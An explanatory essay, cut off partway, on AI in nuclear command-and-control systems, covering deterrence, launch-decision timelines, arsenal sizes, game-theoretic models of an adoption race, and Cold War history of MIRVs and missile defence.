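# AI in nuclear weapons systems: great-power competition and the gap in oversight

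## Nuclear deterrence, command systems and the claim of an oversight gap

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, procedures and networks that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Several of the nine nuclear-armed states are exploring or adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in these systems, or in conventional forces that could find and strike an opponent's nuclear weapons. How far this has gone is mostly secret. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), consider it clear that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They assume that it does so mainly in supporting tasks, such as predictive maintenance, crew training and the routine monitoring of forces.

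Many analysts argue that great-power rivalry, above all between the United States and China, is driving the adoption of AI in nuclear weapons systems while most of its uses there lack agreed rules. Judging that argument requires some understanding of how nuclear deterrence is supposed to work and how little time it can leave for a decision.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm in return. The threat of nuclear retaliation is credible only if the victim could still launch nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. When two opponents both have this capability, neither can expect to escape destruction by striking first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates this condition,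 known as mutual assured destruction, to the late 1950s.

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, calculates the probability that a weapon arrives at its target as the product of the probabilities that it works, that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and that it gets past the enemy's defences. In an invented example where each of these is 90 per cent, the weapon arrives about 73 per cent of the time. If the enemy gets better at finding and hitting launchers, and survival before launch drops to 20 per cent, the chance of arrival falls to about 16 per cent, even though the missile itself has not changed.

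Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities. The department lists bomber bases, submarine bases, missile silos and command centres among the typical targets. A government may want this capability only to limit the damage if war comes anyway. Its rival still has to consider the possibility of a disarming strike, and may build more weapons or keep them readier to fire. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and prompt it to respond in kind.

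Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to race for more of them. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, takes this definition from the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton. The two conditions do not always hold together, since a state may feel safe from a first strike precisely because it has raced for more warheads. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that because anyone can work out what a nuclear war would do to their country, the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states approaches zero. Zatsepina doubts that this reasoning still applies when opaque and very fast software helps to interpret an opponent's moves, particularly as Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence.

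### How much time there is

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors indicate an incoming attack but before it lands. American officials often call this "launch under attack". The option exists mainly because a state that waits may lose its land-based intercontinental missiles, whose silos are in known locations.

There is little time to respond to a nuclear attack before the missiles land. Missiles take a little under thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation. In a minute-by-minute reconstruction by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), an American infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile about one minute after launch. Warning crews must then establish whether the attack is real, and commanders must brief the president on the options. The Nuclear Threat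 Initiative puts the launch procedure at about two minutes for US land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes respectively for all the earlier steps.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ considerably. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that it would be ten at most. They presumably differ on how much of the half hour it would take to confirm the attack and pass on the order. A submarine firing from near the coast would shorten the whole sequence. A 1968 history from the US Air Force's bomber and missile command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), recommended firing on warning as the answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos.

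Such haste could lead the president to fail to respond to a real attack or to order a nuclear response to a false warning, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2019). Nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched.

A nuclear crisis could also unfold more slowly than in the half-hour scenario. The US Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that even during the Cold War, the president had options other than a massive launch within thirty minutes. A war might begin with a limited strike or grow out of a conventional conflict, and bombers and submarines do not have to fire at once to survive. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may in some cases have days or weeks. Software that saves four minutes in a missile alert therefore raises quite different worries from software that influences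 two weeks of intelligence reporting.

### The three largest arsenals

The figures below are from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists that now gives estimates for 2026. A military stockpile consists of the warheads that armed forces could use. The total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

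| State | Military stockpile | Deployed on missiles or at air bases | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |

Separate country studies match the table. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) also puts Russia at about 4,400 warheads, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China at about 620 as of July. All of these figures are outside estimates. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range weapons, was a source of official data for such estimates, but it expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

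About 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are on high alert. China is thought to keep nearly all of its warheads apart from their launchers, which makes its force poorly suited to launch on warning. This may be changing, since China is building an early-warning system and has loaded missiles into new silo fields. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, reports that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang explains changes in the size of the force by changes in the leadership's view of who the main adversary is, while many in Washington see a sprint for parity with the United States.

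The projection is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's present count only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos, and they note that US military intelligence in 1984 projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, which proved far too high. Even 1,500 warheads, an older Pentagon projection for 2035, would be less than half of the current American stockpile. This imbalance matters for AI because if better sensors and software exposed a few dozen additional launchers to attack, China would lose a larger part of its ability to retaliate than Russia or the United States would.

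### What NC3 does and where AI could fit

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that it comprises some 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Engineers added these piecemeal over decades. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard the system must meet as "always/never". Operators must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the damage to the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. These demands conflict because a lock that makes unauthorised use harder can also delay an authorised order.

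US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The AI uses given for each are plausible, but public sources do not establish that all of them are in service.

Force management covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces. For example, a program could use sensor readings to estimate which part of a missile or radio is about to fail, so that technicians can replace it in time.

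Planning means preparing and revising plans for using the weapons. Much of it is a very large problem of matching weapons to targets. AI could propose a revised plan when a target moves or a submarine goes into dock.

Situation monitoring, which includes warning of attack, means gathering and assessing information about friendly forces, opposing forces and events of interest. In the American process, sensors detect an event, analysts combine the data with other intelligence, staff confirm the report by voice with the sensor sites, and a commander judges whether an attack is under way. The process uses two independent sources that rely on different physics, typically infrared satellites and radar, to guard against a fault common to one type of instrument. An image-recognition or signal-sorting system could flag a launch sooner or identify a space rocket as harmless.

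Decision-making, in the narrow sense used here, is the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for the person who decides. It could summarize incoming intelligence for an emergency conference and set out the likely consequences of each option.

Force direction means carrying out the decision to use nuclear weapons, halt their use or disable them. AI might route the order through whatever communication links have survived an attack. A fault in that routing could stop a valid order from arriving.

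Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Some months later, Kristensen and Korda were sure that AI already contributed to many such systems. Part of the disagreement may be over whether maintenance software or a training simulator counts as part of NC3. Shanahan worries at least as much about AI outside NC3, in areas such as intelligence analysis and conventional sensors, whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers without a label showing that AI helped produce it.

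### Older automation, trained systems and the human in the loop

Computers have been used in this field since the 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked radar stations to the centres that directed interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Such automation follows rules that a programmer has written. A simple warning rule might trigger an alarm whenever an infrared signal exceeds a set brightness and rises along a certain kind of path. Even if the rule is bad, an engineer can read it and work out what it will do with a given input.

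Most of what people now call AI is trained on a large number of examples. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it. Such a system can find patterns that no programmer would have thought to specify, but its answers to inputs unlike its training examples are hard to predict, and there are no real examples of nuclear war to train on. The arguments for and against automation in older warning systems therefore only partly apply to trained systems.

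Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people involved. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person authorises the action, as when a missile crew must receive and carry out an order before anything launches. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and the person can only step in to stop it. An example is an air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles unless its operator presses a stop button.

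Terms such as "human in the loop" come from debates about conventional autonomous weapons. They describe the moment of action, so a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm is still in the loop. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* found that nuclear-armed states broadly but loosely agree on keeping a human in the loop, though they have not agreed on definitions or limits for the AI tools that might inform that person.

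### The argument and its four claims

In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) argue that Washington and Beijing have left a dangerous gap in oversight. They note that Presidents Biden and Xi stated in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not address the integration of AI elsewhere in NC3, including in the steps leading up to that decision. The two governments' recent AI plans do not mention the matter either. Mennesson and Harjani attribute the gap to "competitive dynamics that prioritise strategic advantage over strategic stability".

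Mennesson and Harjani expect AI to help nuclear forces with maintenance and perhaps with faster and more accurate warning, and they remark that a blanket refusal to use it would ignore decades of automation. They have better evidence that the two governments have been silent than evidence of why. They ask whether the governments have neglected the subject or are being deliberately vague, but the documents cannot settle which. Public silence is also weak evidence about classified rules. "Oversight gap" is therefore best used for something observable, namely the uses of AI in or against nuclear systems that no agreed rule, public standard or independent review covers.

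So understood, the argument contains four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

1. Rivalry raises the pressure to adopt. If so, officials should cite an opponent's progress when they justify programmes, and adoption should speed up when they believe they are behind. The main counterclaim is that the "never" half of the always/never standard gives nuclear commands a strong reason of their own to go slowly, whatever the rival does.

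2. Adoption can weaken strategic stability. It might do so through mistaken warnings, or, as Shanahan stresses, by making submarines and mobile missiles easier to find and so giving their owner a reason to fire early. Against this, some scholars whom Zatsepina reviews hold that well-designed AI would make warning more reliable and leaders less likely to misread an opponent.

3. Existing rules miss most uses. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no dedicated governance framework for the field, and the way to test the claim is to set the known uses beside the texts that might cover them. Defenders of present arrangements can reply that US policy already requires a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decision, and that Congress has ordered an independent review of nuclear systems for paths to unauthorised or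 inadvertent use.

4. Rivalry blocks better rules. Mennesson and Harjani consider further steps by the two governments unlikely in the short term, but a lack of agreement could also come from the difficulty of defining or inspecting software, which would persist between friendlier states. The counterclaim is that rivals have already found some common ground, since seven nuclear-armed states, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, have publicly endorsed human control in some form.

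## How competition pushes states to adopt AI in nuclear systems

### The security dilemma

The usual explanation of why rivalry would speed up the adoption of AI begins with the security dilemma, the problem that a state that makes itself safer often makes others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Japan had reason to worry, whatever British leaders intended.

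Misunderstanding makes the problem worse. Jervis shows how a government that takes its own peaceful purposes for granted will treat a rival's alarm as evidence of bad intentions. He quotes a 1949 Senate hearing in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty.

Jervis thought that nuclear weapons had made the security dilemma milder. Both superpowers could have a second-strike capability at the same time, and protecting it cost much less than an opponent would have to spend to threaten it, so neither had a purely military reason to answer every increase in the other's forces. AI brings the dilemma back to the extent that it puts second-strike capability in doubt. It may also blur the distinction, which Jervis stressed, between equipment that only protects and equipment that can attack. For example, software that recognises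 missile launchers in satellite images can help to warn of an attack or to plan one.

The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fear of being left behind may push a state to build more automation and AI into its nuclear forces. Zatsepina makes a similar argument about Russia and the West, but calls the analysis conceptual and makes no claim about what Russia has put into service.

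### Two games

Jervis explains the dilemma with two simple games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. To apply them here, suppose States A and B must each choose either to hold back from using AI in nuclear systems or to adopt it quickly. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's number first.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would most like to be the only adopter.

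| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. Adopting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

In a 1903 British army memorandum, which Jervis reprints in part, W. G. Nicholson used similar reasoning about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He argued that Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one, and that if both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent a good deal of money. He concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

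The Stag Hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. In this game, both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A adopts** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back. If A holds back, it can expect 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. If A adopts, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as adopting when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is at least one half.

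The figure of one half depends on the invented numbers. Jervis ranks the outcomes without measuring the distances between them, and argues that the harm from being exploited, which here means holding back alone, drives the dilemma more than anything else. If A expected that outcome to be catastrophic and valued it at −5 instead of 1, it would need to be at least seven-eighths sure that B would hold back. If a secure second-strike capability raised the value to 1.8, a one-in-six chance would be enough. American officials had a similar disagreement over the hydrogen bomb, about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

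### How secrecy can undo restraint

A state that wants mutual restraint needs some reason to believe that its rival is holding back too. Satellites can show that a country is building missile silos, but as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points out, they cannot show what software it runs.

Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B's leaders want a lead enough to adopt AI whatever A does. In the other 70 per cent of cases B would prefer mutual restraint, but B cannot see inside A's command centres either. It may mistake A's maintenance software, or an ambitious speech by one of A's generals, for the start of a rapid programme. If A puts the chance of such a mistake at 30 per cent, the chance that B holds back is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. This is just under one half, so A adopts. If B could clearly see A's restraint and the chance of a mistake were only 5 per cent,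 the figure would be about 0.67 and A would hold back.

B can reason the same way about A. Two governments that both prefer restraint may then adopt AI because each doubts the other, and each one's adoption confirms the other's doubts. Jervis argues that inspection can help when each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to. However, inspecting software is much harder than counting missiles.

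### Adding the cost of accidents

Neither game so far includes the possibility that AI in a nuclear system goes wrong. A false warning or a misrouted order could harm both countries, whichever of them owned the faulty system. Let *k* be the expected cost of such accidents, and suppose that each adopter imposes this cost on both sides. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

| | B holds back | B adopts |
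|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 − *k*, 4 − *k* |
| **A adopts** | 4 − *k*, 1 − *k* | 2 − 2*k*, 2 − 2*k* |

Adopting changes A's result from 3 to 4 − *k* if B holds back, and from 1 − *k* to 2 − 2*k* if B adopts. A gains 1 − *k* either way, so it still adopts whenever *k* is below 1. When both adopt, each state gets 2 − 2*k* instead of 3. If *k* is 0.9, for example, each gets 0.2. This happens because A counts only its own share of the damage and ignores that its adoption lowers B's result by 2 + *k*.

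In the Stag Hunt, the harm from accidents makes restraint easier. Holding back is now A's best choice if *p*, the chance that B is holding back, is at least (1 − *k*)/2. If *k* is 0.5, that chance needs to be only one in four.

When *k* is above 1, a selfish state holds back in both games, whatever it thinks its rival is doing. Much of the disagreement about whether competition will lead to dangerous uses of AI in nuclear systems is therefore about how large *k* is and whether leaders estimate it correctly.

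### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model competitors who can choose how many precautions to take. They designed the model for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but suggest it can apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as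 bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. More enmity and more teams both lower the safety level. A larger *μ* raises it, because skill then matters more to the result than cutting safety does.

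The most surprising result is that, in this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk in that case is zero. It rises to one third if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances. It is about 42 per cent if every team knows everyone's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Full information is not always the most dangerous case, however. With *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, the risk is about 78 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 67 per cent when they know everyone's.

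This differs from the Stag Hunt, where secrecy was harmful, because the competitors learn different things. In the Stag Hunt, a state benefits from learning that its rival is holding back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot stay out of the race, and they learn how strong each competitor is. On this reasoning, a government that shows how it keeps AI away from launch decisions may reassure a rival, while one that advertises how well its software finds submarines gives the rival a reason to hurry.

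Several assumptions of the race model do not suit nuclear commands. In the model, only the winner's safety level matters, but two rival warning systems would both stay in service for years, and a fault in either could start a war. Nuclear deterrence also has no finish line, since a state that adopts AI second can still retaliate if its weapons can survive an attack. And in the model, cutting precautions always improves a team's chance of winning, but a nuclear command may gain no lead from fielding a system it cannot trust. The model fits contests such as the search for an opponent's submarines better, because a lead there might bring a real military advantage and a commander could accept some errors to get it.

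### Why nuclear commands might hold back anyway

The always/never standard requires nuclear weapons to work whenever a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise. Under this standard, a government has three self-interested reasons for caution. First, an accidental launch would probably bring retaliation on its own country, so it has reason to fear one even if it does not care about its rival's safety. Second, leaders have political and personal reasons to keep control of their most powerful weapons, and a system that could act without them would weaken that control. Third, the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the lone adopter gaining an advantage, and it gains none if commanders cannot trust the system in a crisis. Its payoff in the example above is then 3 − *k* instead of 4 − *k*, which is worse than holding back for any accident cost above zero.

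These reasons are strongest for the launch decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to give that decision to a computer. The reasons are weaker for other uses. A nuclear command can use AI that completes sentences in a word processor with little risk. Predictive maintenance is also low-risk as long as technicians check the results. Warning, planning and decision support fall between these uses and the launch decision, and both the benefits and the harm from accidents could be large.

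The "always" half of the standard can also favour adoption. US Air Force and Space Force officials hope that AI will help orders reach their destination quickly and securely, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. A government that fears losing its communications in a first strike may consider the old system more dangerous than the new one. The same officials want humans "in or at least on the loop", and a human on the loop can only intervene in what a machine is already doing.

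Soviet leaders gave up some control to make retaliation more certain. Their Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it could not reach the leadership. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe it as defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation. They also mention two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have called for a US dead hand. Their proposal is close to the kind that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* could not find, although Perimeter itself left the final step to a person.

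Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about automation as a tool of coercion. Leaders who threaten a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to believe because carrying out the threat would lead to their own destruction. Jervis discusses this problem as a game of Chicken, in which mutual defiance is the worst outcome for both sides. A player can win by convincing the other that it will not back down, and a state might do this with a machine that launches nuclear weapons automatically.

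To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz gave members of the UK Parliament and of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. This is the best evidence that a state could gain from being the only one to adopt the most dangerous use of AI, and it weakens the claim that giving up control is never an advantage. But the crisis was imaginary, and respondents knew the system existed. A real government might suspect a bluff or automate its own threats in reply. The experiment also tested only how the targets of a threat respond, not whether Russian leaders would accept the loss of control.

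### What officials and analysts say about rivals

American commanders refer to their rivals when they argue for AI, as we would expect if competition drives adoption. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI tools would help to "maintain our edge over our adversaries". In the same remarks, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, he insisted that AI must never make the decisions. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, went further, saying that the nation that first fully and responsibly harnesses AI for sensing, planning, and command and control will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

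Correll's claim resembles the race model's assumption that finishing first matters enormously. But the claim covers military AI in general, and in the same speech Correll called for AI that preserves human judgement and makes miscalculation less likely. Commanders who want money for new systems also have an incentive to stress the threat from abroad, whatever their main reason for wanting the systems.

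Cotton also cited an overwhelming flow of sensor data and growing cybersecurity concerns as reasons to adopt AI. 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* quotes him on the need to help leaders respond to "complex, time sensitive scenarios". The United States is also replacing its bombers, submarines and land-based missiles while modernising its command systems. In August 2026, Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that Correll had called this a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort and said that new technologies and the threat environment had made decisions about it more urgent. Engineers replacing decades-old equipment would probably consider AI even if the United States had no serious rival.

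Outside the United States, the evidence is mostly about worries and incentives. Su and colleagues cite Chinese experts who fear that American AI could help to track China's mobile missile launchers. They also report that India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan during the May 2025 conflict. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan has a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response, but they do not report that it has done so.

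States can also respond to a rival's AI without adopting AI themselves. Su and colleagues note that Pakistan has developed missiles with several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. They also mention a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that proposes mobile land-based missiles in case AI helps opponents find US submarines. A state under pressure might also move towards launch on warning. These responses could endanger strategic stability even if nuclear commands were very slow to adopt AI.

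The pace of adoption is harder to reconcile with a race. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some uses, such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other military operations and office work. It had already used AI in intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. If American leaders believed they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma over NC3, and that AI there offered a large advantage, they would presumably give it higher priority.

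For command systems and the launch decision, the evidence fits the Stag Hunt better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. American commanders say they want humans to keep the decision, and their doubts are about what others will do. When Cotton was asked in August 2024 about an automated launch system like the one in the film *WarGames*, he said that Strategic Command had no such plans and could only "hope" that adversaries also understood the danger (The Washington Times, 2024). A player in a Stag Hunt might say this, but so might a government that feared accidents enough to hold back whatever its rivals did.

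A government that learns its rival is holding back would also hold back in a Stag Hunt, but would adopt AI anyway in a Prisoner's Dilemma. No public case shows which game applies. Neither China nor the United States has let the other confirm what its software does, so their November 2024 statement on human control reveals little about how either would respond to proven restraint.

The Prisoner's Dilemma better describes competition in conventional surveillance and intelligence analysis. A state gains a military advantage if it alone can find its opponent's launchers, and a state that falls behind may lose part of its ability to retaliate. The armed forces that buy AI tools for this work do not have to meet the always/never standard, and an error in a single report seems to do them little harm. Because the output of these tools can reach the leaders who make nuclear decisions, competition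 can affect those decisions even if no nuclear command chooses to race.

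## Three earlier choices between nuclear advantage and stability

Cold War leaders also had to decide whether to adopt technology that might give them an advantage but make nuclear war more likely. Governments have since declassified many of their papers, and former officials have talked to researchers, so we can compare what leaders knew with what they did. The United States put several warheads on each of its missiles, although many officials wanted a ban. It agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. Soviet leaders had to decide how much of a retaliatory strike to automate.

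### Missiles with several warheads

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several and sends each to a different target. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, and the first test was in August 1968. The Pentagon saw MIRVs as a cheap way to get more firepower out of existing missiles. MIRVs were also a hedge against Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, since a defender would run out of interceptors before the attacker ran out of warheads.

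MIRVs give an advantage to the side that fires first. Suppose States A and B each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile has one warhead and A fires all 100, it destroys about 80 of B's missiles, leaving B with about 20 and A with none. Firing fewer does not help A, because each missile it fires destroys only 0.8 missiles on average.

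If every missile now carries three warheads, A can aim two at each of B's silos by firing 67 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

| Warheads per missile | Missiles A fires | A has left | B has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 missiles | 20 missiles, 20 warheads |
| 3 | 67 | 33 missiles, 99 warheads | 4 missiles, 12 warheads |

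B can make the same calculation, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first. The example leaves out submarines and bombers, which would have let either superpower retaliate even if its silos were destroyed. A first strike would therefore still have been suicidal, but the land-based missiles had become more threatening and harder to protect.

American officials understood this well before they deployed the weapon. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on declassified American records, reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned in January 1968 that the Soviet Union could destroy American missiles in their silos if it put accurate MIRVs on its large SS-9 missiles. The following year, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that each SS-9 could carry eight warheads by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then deliver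 3,200 warheads, about three for each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles. Stability was also official policy. *National Security Decision Memorandum 16* (1969), issued that June, directed the government to maintain forces that would discourage a Soviet first strike in a crisis.

The agency's director, Gerard Smith, was the main advocate of restraint. He proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing missile launchers and banning MIRVs and missile defences. Members of Congress pressed for a halt to testing, and two aides to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, came to support Smith's plan. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird agreed for a while that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but changed his mind in September 1969. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary".

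A ban could be verified only if it came before the missiles were deployed. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but once the missiles were in their silos, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads each one carried. President Richard Nixon did not let Smith put the plan to Soviet negotiators. The United States offered a MIRV ban in April 1970, but Kieninger finds that Nixon and Kissinger attached on-site inspections to make sure that Moscow would refuse. Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought that American intelligence could verify a ban without them. The offer would also have stopped testing while allowing production, which favored the United States because it had nearly finished its tests. The Soviets countered with a ban on production that would have allowed testing.

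Nixon and Kissinger wanted to recover some of the superiority the United States had in the early 1960s. The State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting*, from early in Nixon's presidency, list "dominance" among five strategic options and note that it might restore a first-strike capability. In public, Nixon pointed to the Soviet threat. Time reported that he told reporters SS-9 test warheads had landed in a pattern matching the layout of American silos. According to a later Time article, CIA director Richard Helms spent most of 1969 trying to persuade the White House that the Soviets had not tested MIRVs, until the White House pushed him to soften the agency's estimates. Helms seems to have been right, since Kieninger dates the first Soviet MIRV tests to the summer of 1973.

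The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last through a new five-year agreement on offensive missiles, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. By March 1973 he was telling the chief American negotiator that if the Soviets got equally good MIRVs, "that just makes it a first strike world again". The Soviets deployed MIRVs in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

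Kissinger came close to expressing public regret in December 1974. He told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970, in a briefing quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). In a later memoir extract, Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, he put more blame on the failure to reach a further agreement, after which the Soviets passed the limit of 1,000 MIRVed missiles that Washington had thought intolerable in 1974.

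The new missiles also added to Soviet fears. In a 1992 interview published by the National Security Archive, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, listed American MIRVs among the reasons Moscow expected an attack in the early 1980s.

In this case, more clearly than in the other two, competition displaced concern for stability, because officials had described the danger in detail and their leaders chose the nuclear advantage anyway. But rivalry alone does not explain the choice, since Smith and McNamara faced the same Soviet Union and wanted a ban. Moscow might not have accepted one, however. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises testimony that Soviet arms manufacturers had enough influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces asked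 for. The manufacturers might have pressed for MIRVs whatever the Americans did.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Missile defences can make a first strike more attractive, even though an interceptor can only destroy something already on its way. In the example above, B had just 12 warheads left after A's attack. A few dozen interceptors would be nearly useless against B's original 300 warheads, but they might stop most of those 12. Defences therefore also give a rival a reason to build more warheads.

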